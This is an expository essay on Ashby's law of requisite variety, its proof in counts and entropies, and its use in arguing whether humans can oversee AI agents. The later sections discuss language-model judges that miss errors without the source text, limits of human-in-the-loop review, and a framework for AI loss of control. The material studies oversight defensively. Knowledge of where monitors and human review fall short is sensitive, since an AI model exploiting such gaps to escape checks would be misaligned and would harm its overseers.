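# Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety and Human Oversight of Automated Systems

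## Variety, regulation and control in Ashby's cybernetics

The law of requisite variety is a theorem that whatever keeps a system's outcomes within bounds must have enough distinct responses to counter the disturbances that would otherwise push them out. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, published it in 1956 as part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Writers on automation and artificial intelligence often cite the law to argue that people cannot govern a system more complex than they are. Whether the law supports this argument depends on the meaning of its terms, several of which Ashby defined more narrowly than people use them in ordinary speech.

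Ashby (1903–1972) studied at Cambridge and at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. From 1930 he worked for most of three decades as a psychiatrist and researcher in English mental hospitals. In 1948, as director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, he built the homeostat, a machine that returned to equilibrium after a disturbance. He moved to the University of Illinois in 1960 and retired in 1970. His interest in control was fundamentally clinical. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) wrote that his purpose was to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick patient "of fearful complexity". He wrote for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists, and required no mathematics beyond elementary algebra.

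Ashby described cybernetics, then a young subject, as a theory of machines that studies how they behave, regardless of what they are made of. If a quantity oscillates regularly, it hardly matters whether it is the position of a point on a wheel or a voltage in a circuit. This approach provides a single vocabulary for an automatic pilot and a cerebellum, which engineers and anatomists had until then described in terms that hid their similarity. Ashby also hoped for a method that would cope with complexity. For two centuries, he wrote, scientists had mostly studied systems in which they could vary one factor at a time, which they cannot do with a brain, an ant-hill or an economy.

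Ashby's cybernetics starts with everything a system might do and asks why it does one thing rather than another. It takes for granted that a rabbit's egg will grow, and asks why the egg becomes a rabbit rather than a dog, a fish or a tumour. Biologists of the older school asked why the egg changed at all, and found the answer in its supplies of energy.

### Variety and the observer

For Ashby, the information a message carries depends on the set of messages that could have been sent. He imagined two soldiers held prisoner in different countries, whose wives each receive the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoner choose among "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". The other allows only "I am well", which there means no more than "I am alive", so the wives learn different things from the same words. By the same reasoning, a status report is of little use if it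 would have read the same whatever happened.

The variety of such a set is the number of elements that somebody can tell apart. The twelve letters c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a have a variety of three, because only a, b and c occur among them. Ashby also used the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A pack of 52 playing cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. A set whose members are all alike has a variety of zero bits, since the logarithm of 1 is 0.

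Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. One exercise in the book concerns a farmer who can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex, and his wife, who can tell the sex but not the breed. He distinguishes 3 bits and she distinguishes 1, so together they can sort the chicks into sixteen classes, which is 4 bits.

These numbers depend on the observer as well as the set. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991), a reprint of a 1958 paper, illustrates this with a set of small and capital letters, such as b, c, a, a, C, a, B, a. Someone who goes by shape counts five different elements, and someone who goes by letter counts three. The book makes the same point with a semaphore that has two arms, each with eight positions. A nearby observer can distinguish 64 signals, but a distant one cannot tell which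 arm is which and can distinguish only 36. Stating a system's variety therefore requires specifying the observer and which differences matter to them, and critics cite this dependence as one of their objections to the law.

### A water bath and its thermostat

A laboratory water bath with a thermostat, an example Ashby used himself, illustrates the remaining terms. Someone wants to keep the water within an *acceptable set* of temperatures, from 36°C to 37°C. The water's temperature is the *essential variable* (E), a quantity that must stay within limits for the arrangement to succeed. Ashby took the idea from survival. A mouse escaping from a cat may pass through many postures and temperatures and remain within the set of states that people would call "a living mouse", but a mouse in four pieces is outside that set.

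A *disturbance* (D) is anything that would drive the temperature out of range if nothing responded to it: a cold flask that somebody lowers into the water, a draught, a patch of sunlight. The *regulator* (R) is whatever selects the responses, here the thermostat and its heater. Between them stands the *outcome table* (T), the set of facts that fix which outcome follows from each pairing of disturbance and response. The regulator has to take those facts as given. With invented figures, and a bath that rests at 36.5°C when the heater is on low, the table might look like this:

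| | Heater high | Heater low | Heater off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold flask goes in | 36.5°C | 34.5°C | 32.5°C |
| Nothing happens | 38.5°C | 36.5°C | 34.5°C |
| Sunlight falls on the bath | 40.5°C | 38.5°C | 36.5°C |

Ashby treated such a table as a game. The disturbance determines the row, the regulator then selects a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Here the regulator wins every time by setting the heater to high for the flask, low for an undisturbed bath and off for sunlight. If the heater jams on low, the three disturbances produce three different temperatures, so their variety passes through to the water, which good regulation would prevent. Ashby suggested comparing two water baths by their temperature records over a day of similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose record doesn't show which disturbances occurred.

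A regulator can block disturbances passively, as a tortoise's shell does when it reduces many kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing. A fencer without armour is at the other extreme, and survives by watching the opponent closely and parrying. Ashby's theory is mostly about the fencer's kind of defence, in which the regulator must receive information about the disturbance before it can respond suitably.

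The rules of the game let the regulator respond to the disturbance itself, as a mouse does when it runs for its hole before the cat's claws reach it. A real thermostat can respond only after the water has begun to cool or warm. Ashby showed that regulation based on errors can never be perfect, because holding the temperature exactly constant would remove the regulator's only source of information about what to correct. Such regulation is still useful, but only where small errors, such as a slightly cool bath, are tolerable, since the regulator uses them to prevent larger ones.

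### Who sets the target

Ashby was explicit that somebody must decide what is wanted, such as keeping the bath at 36.5°C, before regulation can start. His book assumes throughout that outside considerations have settled this. The theory applies equally to a device that must keep an incubating room hot and one that must keep a cold store cold.

Ashby distinguished control, which sets the bounds for outcomes, from regulation, which keeps outcomes within them. The *controller* (C) decides which outcome is the target, and the regulator must then achieve it despite disturbances. The terms are easy to confuse because in everyday English a thermostat "controls" the temperature. In Ashby's usage, the thermostat regulates the temperature and the person who turns the dial controls it.

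Control in this sense depends on regulation. Ashby's first table has three disturbances, three responses and three possible outcomes, a, b and c. Whatever the disturbance, each response produces a different outcome, so the regulator can always produce any of the three. A regulator that always chooses the right response therefore gives the controller, C, complete control over the outcome. If C chooses a, then b, then a again, then c twice, the outcomes follow that sequence whatever the disturbances. To do this, the regulator needs information about the target from C and about the disturbance from D. The controller does not have to respond to disturbances, so whoever sets the dial of the water bath need not know about flasks and sunlight, provided that the thermostat compensates for them.

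The proviso is demanding because a regulator may be perfect for one target and poor for another. In the invented table above, only 36.5°C appears in every row. An owner who turns the dial to 38.5°C will get it on quiet and sunny days, but when a cold flask goes in, the heater at full power reaches only 36.5°C. Ashby made the point with a second table of five disturbances and four responses. Its regulator can always secure outcome a, can secure b against only some of the disturbances and can never secure c, so a controller with authority over the regulator still cannot obtain c.

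People can be regulators as well as controllers. Ashby's example is a railway signalman with several trains approaching his section at once. The disturbance is the whole pattern of arrivals in space and time, the responses are patterns of signals and points, and the outcome table consists of the track layout and the mechanics of trains. The acceptable set includes "no collision" and probably other conditions. In fog, the signalman knows that a disturbance has arrived but has trouble finding out where his trains are, so full regulation becomes difficult or impossible even though his levers still work.

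### Constraint and simplified description

Ashby used the term *constraint* for cases where the variety of a set is smaller under one condition than under another. British traffic lights, for example, have three lamps, each of which can be on or off, so eight combinations are possible. The lights show only four of them, so their variety is 2 bits rather than 3. Similarly, a signalman's job is manageable because timetables and track rule out most conceivable arrangements of trains.

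Constraints differ in severity. If a sergeant lines up a squad and forbids neighbours to share a birthday, he excludes few arrangements, but if he forbids anyone to stand to the left of a taller man, he leaves only one, unless two of the men are equally tall. Because of constraints, multiplying the number of values each component can take can overestimate a system's variety. Cars that come in 10 ages, 8 horsepowers and 12 colours could be of 960 types, or 9.9 bits, but a dealer's stock has that variety only if it includes every combination. Multiplying the numbers of settings in a large automated system can likewise overstate how many situations its overseers will face.

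Constraint limits the variety that actually occurs. An observer can also reduce variety by ignoring some differences, and Ashby worked out that this is safe when the remaining partial knowledge is complete in itself. For example, the rules that even times even is even, even times odd is even and odd times odd is odd are a tiny part of the truth about multiplication, but they answer every question that can be put in terms of odd and even. Knowing only the products of 2 and 4 with each other is incomplete because it doesn't include 4 times 8, even though 8 is one of those products.

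A *homomorphism* is a simplification of the first sort. The observer merges some of a machine's states into groups, and the machine remains predictable when described by the groups alone. Ashby's example has five states: a leads to e, c leads to a, d leads to b, and b and e each stay where they are. An observer who cannot tell a from d, or b from e, sees three states, K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). This observer can still predict the machine, because L always leads to K, K always leads to M, and M stays at M. A second observer, who groups a, b and c as P, and d and e as Q, also loses detail but sees P sometimes lead to Q and sometimes stay at P, and cannot predict which will happen.

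A simplification can be predictable and still be unfit for use. Treating all five states as one also gives a predictable machine, but a useless one. If state e is dangerous and state b harmless, the first observer's description hides the difference that matters by putting both under M. Ashby allowed for this by requiring that partial knowledge be sufficient for the observer's practical purpose as well as complete in itself. When a system is so large that its full detail would overwhelm anyone, he thought, the observer "must give up any ambition to know the whole system" and look for a description that meets both conditions. He showed that such descriptions exist for small machines with fixed rules, but not that every large system has one. He added that two observers who simplify the same system differently may truthfully report different behaviour.

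With the water bath, a person sets the target and a device does the regulating. On the railway, a person does the regulating, using a timetable and a simplified picture of the line. A complex automated system is harder to place, since it may create disturbances of its own while also doing the regulating that a signalman once did. A person overseeing it might try to answer each fault as it arises, or might only choose the targets and rely on other people and machines to meet them. This raises the question of which of these roles a person can actually fill.

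## The law, its proof and its limits as a theorem

Whether a person can fill a role depends partly on how many different responses the role demands. Ashby worked this out with an abstract version of the table game, with letters as outcomes. D picks a row, and R, knowing the row, picks a column. R wants one particular letter or, failing that, as few different letters as possible over many plays.

In some tables, R can stay in one column and get the same letter from several rows, which makes the game too easy to be interesting. Ashby therefore considered only tables in which no column contains the same letter twice. In such a table, if R never changes column, every row gives a different outcome, so D's choice of row determines the result.

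### Counting the outcomes

To prove the law, suppose the table has r rows and c columns. A letter can appear at most once in each column, so it appears at most c times, and R can use it to answer at most c rows. To answer all r rows, R therefore needs at least r/c different letters. With 12 rows and 3 columns, at least 4 different outcomes will occur once D has played every row, whatever R plays. A regulator with one response leaves the outcomes as varied as the disturbances. With two responses it can at best halve that variety, and with three it can at best cut it to a third.

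Ashby illustrated the argument with a table of nine rows and three columns. The last column below, which is not in his book, shows the outcomes when R plays as well as possible.

| D's row | α | β | γ | Best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | k |
| 2 | k | e | f | k |
| 3 | m | k | a | k |
| 4 | b | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | q | c | c |
| 6 | h | h | m | h |
| 7 | j | d | d | j |
| 8 | a | p | j | j |
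| 9 | l | n | h | h |

The law gives a lower bound of 9/3, or three outcomes. R can get k from each of the first three rows, but the best possible play across the whole table leaves five outcomes: k, b, c, h and j. Five is the fewest possible because no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so these rows always produce five different outcomes.

This doesn't contradict the law, which gives only the least variety that could remain, "assuming that everything falls as favourably as possible". Stacking three copies of Ashby's first table, one with the letters a, b and c, one with d, e and f, and one with g, h and i, makes a more favourable nine-row table, in which R can hold the outcomes to a, d and g. Both tables have nine disturbances and three responses, so the results differ only because the letters are arranged differently. Requisite variety is therefore necessary for regulation but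 not sufficient.

The law is also only about the number of distinct outcomes, regardless of whether they are the desired ones. If the target is a and R produces c every time, the outcomes have the smallest possible variety, but R loses every game.

### The law in bits

Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes in bits, then

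V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

If the disturbances have a variety of 10 bits and the outcomes may have a variety of no more than 2 bits, the regulator's responses need a variety of at least 8 bits. This means that a regulator needs at least 256 different responses to hold 1,024 possible disturbances to 4 outcomes.

The law sets a minimum on the variety of outcomes, V_O ≥ V_D − V_R. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, reverses the inequality, printing V_O ≤ V_D − V_R, and infers that a regulator with more variety than the disturbances counters them perfectly. A table with two rows, a b c and d e f, shows that this is false. D picks the row and R picks the column, so R has three moves against D's two, and no column repeats a letter. But the rows have no letter in common, so they produce different outcomes whatever R does. When V_R exceeds V_D, the correct formula puts the minimum below zero bits,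 which rules nothing out.

### The law in entropies

Counting treats every disturbance alike, whether it happens hourly or once in a century. Ashby therefore proved a second version using entropy, which measures the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. The entropy of n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n, and it is lower if some are more likely than others. H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances. H(R|D), which Ashby wrote as H_D(R), is the uncertainty that remains about the response when the disturbance is known.

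The ban on repeated letters in a column now becomes the condition that, for a given response, the outcome E is at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).

The joint uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever of them an observer learns first, so

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

Replacing H(D|R) with H(E|R), which is at least as large, gives

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).

The right-hand side is the joint entropy of R and E, which can never exceed the sum of their separate entropies, H(R) + H(E). Hence

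H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E),

and moving H(R) across gives the law:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The electronic edition of Ashby's book has H_D(E) in the last line, a misprint for H_D(R).

The new term, H(R|D), is a penalty for responses unrelated to the disturbance. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, or how much the response tells us about the disturbance. The law therefore limits regulation by how far the responses depend on the disturbances, and a large repertoire doesn't help if the regulator chooses from it without regard to the disturbance.

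The water bath, with invented figures, shows the difference. Suppose the cold flask, the quiet spell and the sunlight are equally likely, so that H(D) is 1.58 bits. With the heater jammed on low, the temperature also has an entropy of 1.58 bits. If a broken thermostat picks high, low or off at random, H(R) rises to 1.58 bits, but so does H(R|D), and the two cancel. The temperature now takes five values instead of three, with an entropy of about 2.2 bits, so switching the heater at random is worse than leaving it on low.

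A thermostat wired backwards still responds to the disturbance, switching the heater off for the cold flask and to high for the sunlight. H(R|D) is then zero and the law would allow perfect regulation, but the water goes to 32.5°C, 36.5°C and 40.5°C. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) addresses this gap with a separate "law of requisite knowledge", which requires the regulator to know which action suits each disturbance. Conant and Ashby went further in 1970 with a theorem that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

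### Shannon's correction channel

Ashby found the law while studying regulation in biology and only later recognised its relation to a theorem about telephone and telegraph signals. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had proved that theorem in 1948 as Theorem 10 of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

Shannon considered a source that sends 1,000 binary digits a second over a line that corrupts 1 in 100. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. The other 81 bits a second are the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the message, which Shannon called the equivocation. He then imagined an observer who sees both the original and the received message and sends corrections over a separate channel. Suitable coding can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if that channel's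 capacity is at least equal to the equivocation, but not if it is less.

The proof of impossibility closely resembles Ashby's. Let x be the message sent, y the message received and z the correction signal. Shannon showed that

H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y) − H(z),

which means that the uncertainty left after correction is at least the equivocation minus the entropy of the corrections. For Ashby, noise corresponds to disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator, while the "message" to be preserved is simply constancy. He concluded that a regulator can remove no more variety than it can carry as a communication channel.

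Ashby's law matches the other half of Shannon's theorem less exactly. That half guarantees that errors can be corrected if there is enough capacity. A receiver who learns that a binary digit is wrong can always correct it by flipping it. But Ashby's regulator cannot change the outcome table, and there may be no response in it that counteracts a given disturbance.

In one of Ashby's exercises on this version of the law, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, in a code that carries 2 bits per letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, far too little for complete regulation when the divisions' variety can reach ten million. Even perfect intelligence would not solve his problem, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve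 hours, or 360,000 bits a day. A regulator can therefore fail because it lacks information or the means to act.

Another exercise uses the capacity of a ship's controls to estimate a limit on the disturbances they must counter. The bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds and choose one of fifty rudder positions every second, which together come to about 6.3 bits a second. These controls are normally enough for full regulation, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship cannot normally require more than that. The weather and the sea can vary in far more ways, but most of these make no difference to how anyone should steer.

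### Buffering and the four remedies

The counting proof applies only to tables in which no column repeats a letter, but many real situations contain such repeats. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks, gin and sherry, are enough to satisfy whoever comes, because both men drink sherry.

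Ashby extended the law to cover repeats. If a letter can appear up to k times in each column, R can use it to answer up to k times as many rows, and the minimum number of outcomes falls from r/c to r/(kc). Writing K for log₂ k, the law becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − K − V_R.

K is the *buffering*, the variety that the situation absorbs without a new response from the regulator. A water bath with a bigger tank has more buffering, because adding a small flask or a slightly larger one leaves the water at practically the same temperature.

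Leaving out K produces a popular but stronger claim, that a regulator must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, reject this as a general rule. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The example somewhat understates the bacterium's variety, because the bacterium chooses repeatedly, and ten successive choices between two actions amount to 10 bits. It still shows that a creature doesn't need a separate action for every situation it meets.

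Some writers account for repeats when they count the disturbances. Ryan, for instance, counts two disturbances as one if the same response counters both, so the butler faces two kinds of guest rather than three. He adds that this way of counting "does a lot of the work" in the law and is the key assumption for any real application. An analyst can merge the disturbances or subtract K, but doing both for the same repeats would correct for them twice.

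*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, requires the variety of the human overseers, multiplied by whatever amplification their tools provide, to match the variety of the agents. It concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the agents' behaviour multiplies with their number and tools while human capacity stays fixed. This may well be true of many companies, but Ashby's mathematics doesn't prove it, since the framework's inequality has no term for buffering or for tolerable variation in outcomes.

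The full formula has four terms and so suggests four remedies for a regulator that falls short. Suppose there are 10 bits of disturbance, 2 bits of tolerable outcomes, no buffering and only 6 bits of responses. The gap is 2 bits, and any of the following changes would close it:

| Remedy | Change needed | In a water bath |
|---|---|---|
| Accept more varied outcomes | 16 tolerable outcomes instead of 4 | Allow a wider range of temperatures |
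| Reduce the disturbances | 256 instead of 1,024 | Keep the bath out of the sun |
| Increase buffering | Up to 4 disturbances with the same outcome under one response | Use a larger or better insulated tank |
| Add responses | 256 instead of 64 | Add heater settings |

A regulator with enough variety meets the law's condition, but this does not guarantee control. The outcome table must also contain the desired outcomes, and the regulator must choose the responses that produce them.

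Ashby's own list, in his chapter on very large systems, is arranged differently. It includes lowering the standard of what is acceptable, which he thought "somewhat trivial", and increasing the regulator's power, which he said should never be forgotten but didn't pursue. He was mainly interested in discovering constraints, which mean that the disturbances have less variety than they seemed to have. Finding a constraint and moving the bath out of the sun both lower the correct figure for V_D, but only moving the bath changes anything in the world. Buffering isn't on the list, although the book covers it in the extended formula and the example of the tortoise's shell.

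The formula does not include the size of the system. Ashby warned against blaming size for difficulties that come from the variety of the disturbances. The two often go together, because a larger machine has more parts in unknown states and more places where the outside world can interfere. But a large system whose parts are well isolated and start from known states could be easier to regulate than a small one without these advantages.

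If the disturbances really are too varied for a regulator of fixed capacity, rearranging the regulator internally will not help. Ashby expected such a regulator to achieve part of its goal and to choose which part. An ecologist might control outbreaks of a disease rather than its spread into new areas, and a psychotherapist might decide which symptoms to neglect.

### Regulating by error

When a regulator works from errors, as a thermostat does, information about the disturbance travels from D through the table T to the outcome E, and only then to R. Engineers call this feedback, in contrast to feedforward regulation, which acts before the disturbance has had its effect. The body uses feedback when it makes more red blood cells in thin mountain air, because it responds to the shortage of oxygen in the tissues, without information about the decision to climb.

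Ashby stated that a regulator, R, that responds only to the outcome achieves nothing under the strict rules of the game. If two different disturbances led to the same outcome, R would respond identically to both, so the same letter would appear twice in one column, which the rules forbid. Every disturbance therefore produces a different outcome, and R removes no variety.

Real thermostats work despite this result because the temperature drifts gradually and small errors are tolerable. Where the first error would be a disaster, the regulator needs earlier information. Ashby's example was merchants who cabled ahead of a ship so that the port could prepare for its perishable cargo.

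Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, applied this idea to language models that judge the output of other language models. In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages, one of which gave a price range, but answered that the passages did not settle the question. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it caught the mistake. On a larger set of claims, the accuracy of three judges was between 0.565 and 0.587 without access to the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

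Feedback from an uninformed judge could also make answers worse. In a test of following instructions, the model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met 70%. They met 87% when the model was told to revise without any advice, and 90% when it was given an accurate list of the failures.

Kumar and colleagues call the uninformed judge an error-controlled regulator in Ashby's sense, but the term fits only loosely. A thermostat, for example, can measure the temperature it regulates. A judge without the source cannot observe whether an answer agrees with it, so the judge may receive no error signal. The theory also predicted the results poorly. Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues divided their predictions into 83 testable clauses. They tested 81, of which 32 met the standard they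 had set, and most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. The experiments are better evidence that a judge needs the right information than that Ashby's formulas can predict its performance.

### A theorem about tables

Those failures don't count against the law, which, according to Ashby, "owes nothing to experiment". It rules out certain arrangements of letters in a rectangular table, much as geometry rules out making a square with only three objects at the corners. No new circuit or material can overturn it. Dewhurst later took a less flattering view of its logical character, calling it a "limited tautology" in *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991).

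Experiment is needed to test whether a particular table describes a particular situation. The analyst has to decide what counts as a disturbance, which outcomes are different enough to matter and which facts the regulator must take as given. Ashby allowed the analyst to change these choices. If a machine's electricity supply fluctuates, so that the same disturbance and response don't always lead to the same outcome, the analyst can restore a definite table by counting the fluctuations among the disturbances. This makes V_D larger, and the regulator may need more responses than it first seemed to.

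Ashby knew that applying the law was riskier than proving it. He claimed that Hitler's control over Germany, as far as regulation went, "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the claim had yet to be tested, and that its chief virtue for the time being was its exactness.

A count of responses also may not show whether they are of the right kind. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticises the law for ignoring scale, and proposes that large disturbances need correspondingly large responses. A building with a thousand separately adjustable radiators has an enormous number of possible settings, but none will warm it when the boiler breaks down. In Ashby's terms, the row for a broken boiler contains no acceptable outcome, which cannot be detected by counting rows and columns, as the law does.

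*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed for legal oversight of AI agents, applies the law without claiming too much. The paper argues that a single audit is the wrong kind of check on agents that keep generating new behaviour, because the auditor acts once and the agents act continuously. It calls this argument "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

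## Which part of the law describes a human overseer

Ashby's law compares the variety of a regulator's responses with the variety of the disturbances. Before asking whether people can match an automated system, an analyst has to decide which role each plays. The person might be the regulator, with the system's behaviour as the disturbance. The person might instead be the controller, who sets a target for the system to meet, or might combine with some tools to form a single regulator. Whether people can match the system may depend on the roles assigned, even when the people and the software stay the same.

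### The person as regulator

Consider an invented example. A shop uses software to decide customers' refund claims. The software makes 600 decisions an hour, and a human reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one. One reviewer can therefore check 120 decisions an hour, a fifth of the total, and checking them all would take five reviewers. (The 30 seconds is a guess, but experiments have measured how much people can take in and act on.)

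In this arrangement, the disturbance is the hour's pattern of right and wrong decisions, the responses are the reviewer's reversals, and the outcome is the pattern of errors left over. If any of the hour's 600 decisions might be wrong, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible patterns, or 600 bits of variety. A reviewer who can reverse or uphold each of 120 decisions has 120 bits of responses. Under any fixed set of reversals, different patterns of error leave different results, so there is no buffering. By Ashby's law, at least 480 bits of variety therefore remain in the outcome.

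That count gives every pattern equal weight, however unlikely. Suppose the software gets 1 decision in 100 wrong, at random. The entropy of its errors is then about 48 bits an hour, and there are about six errors to correct. The reviewer could deal with those six decisions in three minutes if somebody pointed them out. But checking 120 decisions at random yields at most about 10 of the 48 bits, and on average finds only one of the six errors. The reviewer lacks information about which decisions are wrong, so having more ways to respond wouldn't help.

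Whether the shop should worry depends on its acceptable set. If it can tolerate five wrong refunds an hour, one reviewer is roughly enough on average. The software's internal complexity doesn't affect the calculation. A program with billions of internal settings that can only pay or refuse still gives the reviewer at most one bit per claim.

The responses of a person in this role, and the information behind them, must therefore be varied enough to handle the errors that matter. People who argue that human oversight is impossible in principle tend to assign the overseer this role.

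### The person as controller

Now suppose the same reviewer stops checking decisions and sets limits instead. The software may pay no more than £50 on any claim and no more than £2,000 in any hour. The disturbances are now the customers' claims, honest and fraudulent, and the software is the regulator that must keep payments within the limits. It can do so whether customers make 600 claims an hour or 6,000, because it only has to keep a running total and stop paying at the limit. If the reviewer picks one of 16 hourly limits each morning, the choice carries 4 bits a day.

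The software's variety must now match that of the claims, while the reviewer needs only one setting for each target the shop might want. The law still applies in full, but the larger requirement is on the software, and somebody still has to establish that the software meets it.

A drawback of the change is that the shop now regulates how much money it can lose, not whether each claim is decided correctly. Refusing a customer who is owed £40 stays within both limits, and so does paying £40 on a fraudulent claim. Once the hour's payments reach £2,000, honest claimants have to wait too. If the shop has promised every customer a correct decision, someone or something must still get each claim right.

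### People and tools as one regulator

The shop could also buy a second program that reads all 600 decisions, reverses the obvious mistakes and refers the doubtful cases to the reviewer. If the analyst treats the reviewer and this program as one regulator, their combined variety must match the variety of the refund software's errors. The reviewer needs to match only the variety of the cases the program refers, so 120 referrals an hour would be manageable.

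The program's responses count towards the total only if they depend on the errors in the right way. A checking program that reversed decisions at random would add errors.

The analyst chooses where to draw the boundary. The shop could put the refund software inside the regulator and count the customers' claims as the disturbance. The software would then contribute variety on the regulator's side, but the analyst would still have to count its faults among the disturbances to keep the outcome table definite, as with Ashby's fluctuating electricity supply.

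| Role of the person | Disturbance | Whose variety must match it | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The software's decisions | The person's | Information about the errors that matter, and a response to each |
| Controller | Events in the world, such as claims | The software's | A setting for each target anyone may want |
| Part of a regulator with tools | The software's decisions, or events in the world | The person's and the tools' together | Capacity for whatever the tools pass on |

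### Supervisory control

Engineers were studying such arrangements long before there were AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In 1983 nine specialists met in Florida to discuss people who had stopped operating machines directly and now supervised computers that did so. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of the meeting, compares this work with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and later summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

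The report gives a strict and a broad definition. Under the strict definition, the computer reads its own sensors and acts on the readings, with only general authorisation from the supervisor. Under the broad definition, the computer may only condense data for display, or translate the supervisor's commands into detailed actions without responding to new information itself. The two can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer in both cases.

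A supervisor's work has five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. In *Automation*, Sheridan later listed diagnosing problems as a separate step and doubted that a single model could cover all the steps. In Ashby's terms, planning and instructing are the work of a controller, while monitoring and intervening are the work of a regulator. A supervisor therefore moves between the two roles and may have enough variety for one but not the other.

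The division of labour can also vary with the disturbance. Sheridan and Hennessy describe nuclear power plants in which an extreme abnormality triggers the main safeguards electronically, and the operators then take follow-up actions. The operators manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that a supervisor couldn't be aware of every event in a complex system, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even if they were available. They still thought supervision could work, because one supervisor with a computer can direct many low-level controllers. They conjectured that the more levels a wrong command passes through, the more likely it is to cause a loss of control, unless the subordinates interpret it sensibly. They also warned that separating the levels, which is efficient in normal operation, makes it hard to tell the system's state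 when something goes wrong.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Sheridan's shift from operator to supervisor to describe human oversight of AI agents, but notes that he was thinking of physical systems with clear ground truth. An operator can usually find out whether a tank is full, but people may still disagree about whether a contract written by an agent is sound long after the agent has finished.

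### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

Writers on AI often speak of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command", three models that *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists as traditional. Usage varies, but roughly, a human in the loop approves each action, a human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, and a human in command sets goals or limits.

If the refund reviewer must approve each decision, none takes effect without a check. But only 120 claims an hour go through, so the queue grows by 480 an hour and customers have to wait. If the reviewer only monitors, all 600 decisions an hour take effect, and the reviewer never sees four-fifths of them. A shortage of human capacity therefore causes delay in the first case and undetected errors in the second. Under pressure from the queue, a reviewer who must approve each decision may start approving claims without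 reading them, which makes the first case much like the second.

An overseer's control depends on both what they see and when they see it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its later commands. And if an agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control over the action. Setting limits avoids this last problem only if they take effect before the action does.

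### Control without directing the AI

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed recent argument for looking beyond the person as regulator. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. The goals must also require some action, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise. Winning a lottery once does not count as control either, because the winner cannot do it reliably. This definition covers both what Ashby called control and what he called regulation.

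On their account, whoever wants to be in control must be able to set and change goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have requisite variety. Whatever they rely on must also pursue goals sufficiently aligned with their own.

Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will actually do. A heater may be powerful enough for the coldest night but have a setting that keeps it from running at full power. They hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety, which seems right. A refund reviewer who can reverse any decision but in practice approves them all has a large intrinsic variety and an effective variety of zero.

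They also argue that variety has a time dimension. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year won't keep a room comfortable, however many heater settings it has. Similarly, a reviewer may know the right response to a fraudulent refund but spot it only after the money has gone.

They use "variety" more loosely than Ashby does in one respect. They say that a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety. In Ashby's sense, the heater may have plenty of variety, but as with the broken boiler, no setting is strong enough. Their broader notion of capacity is useful in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover all of it.

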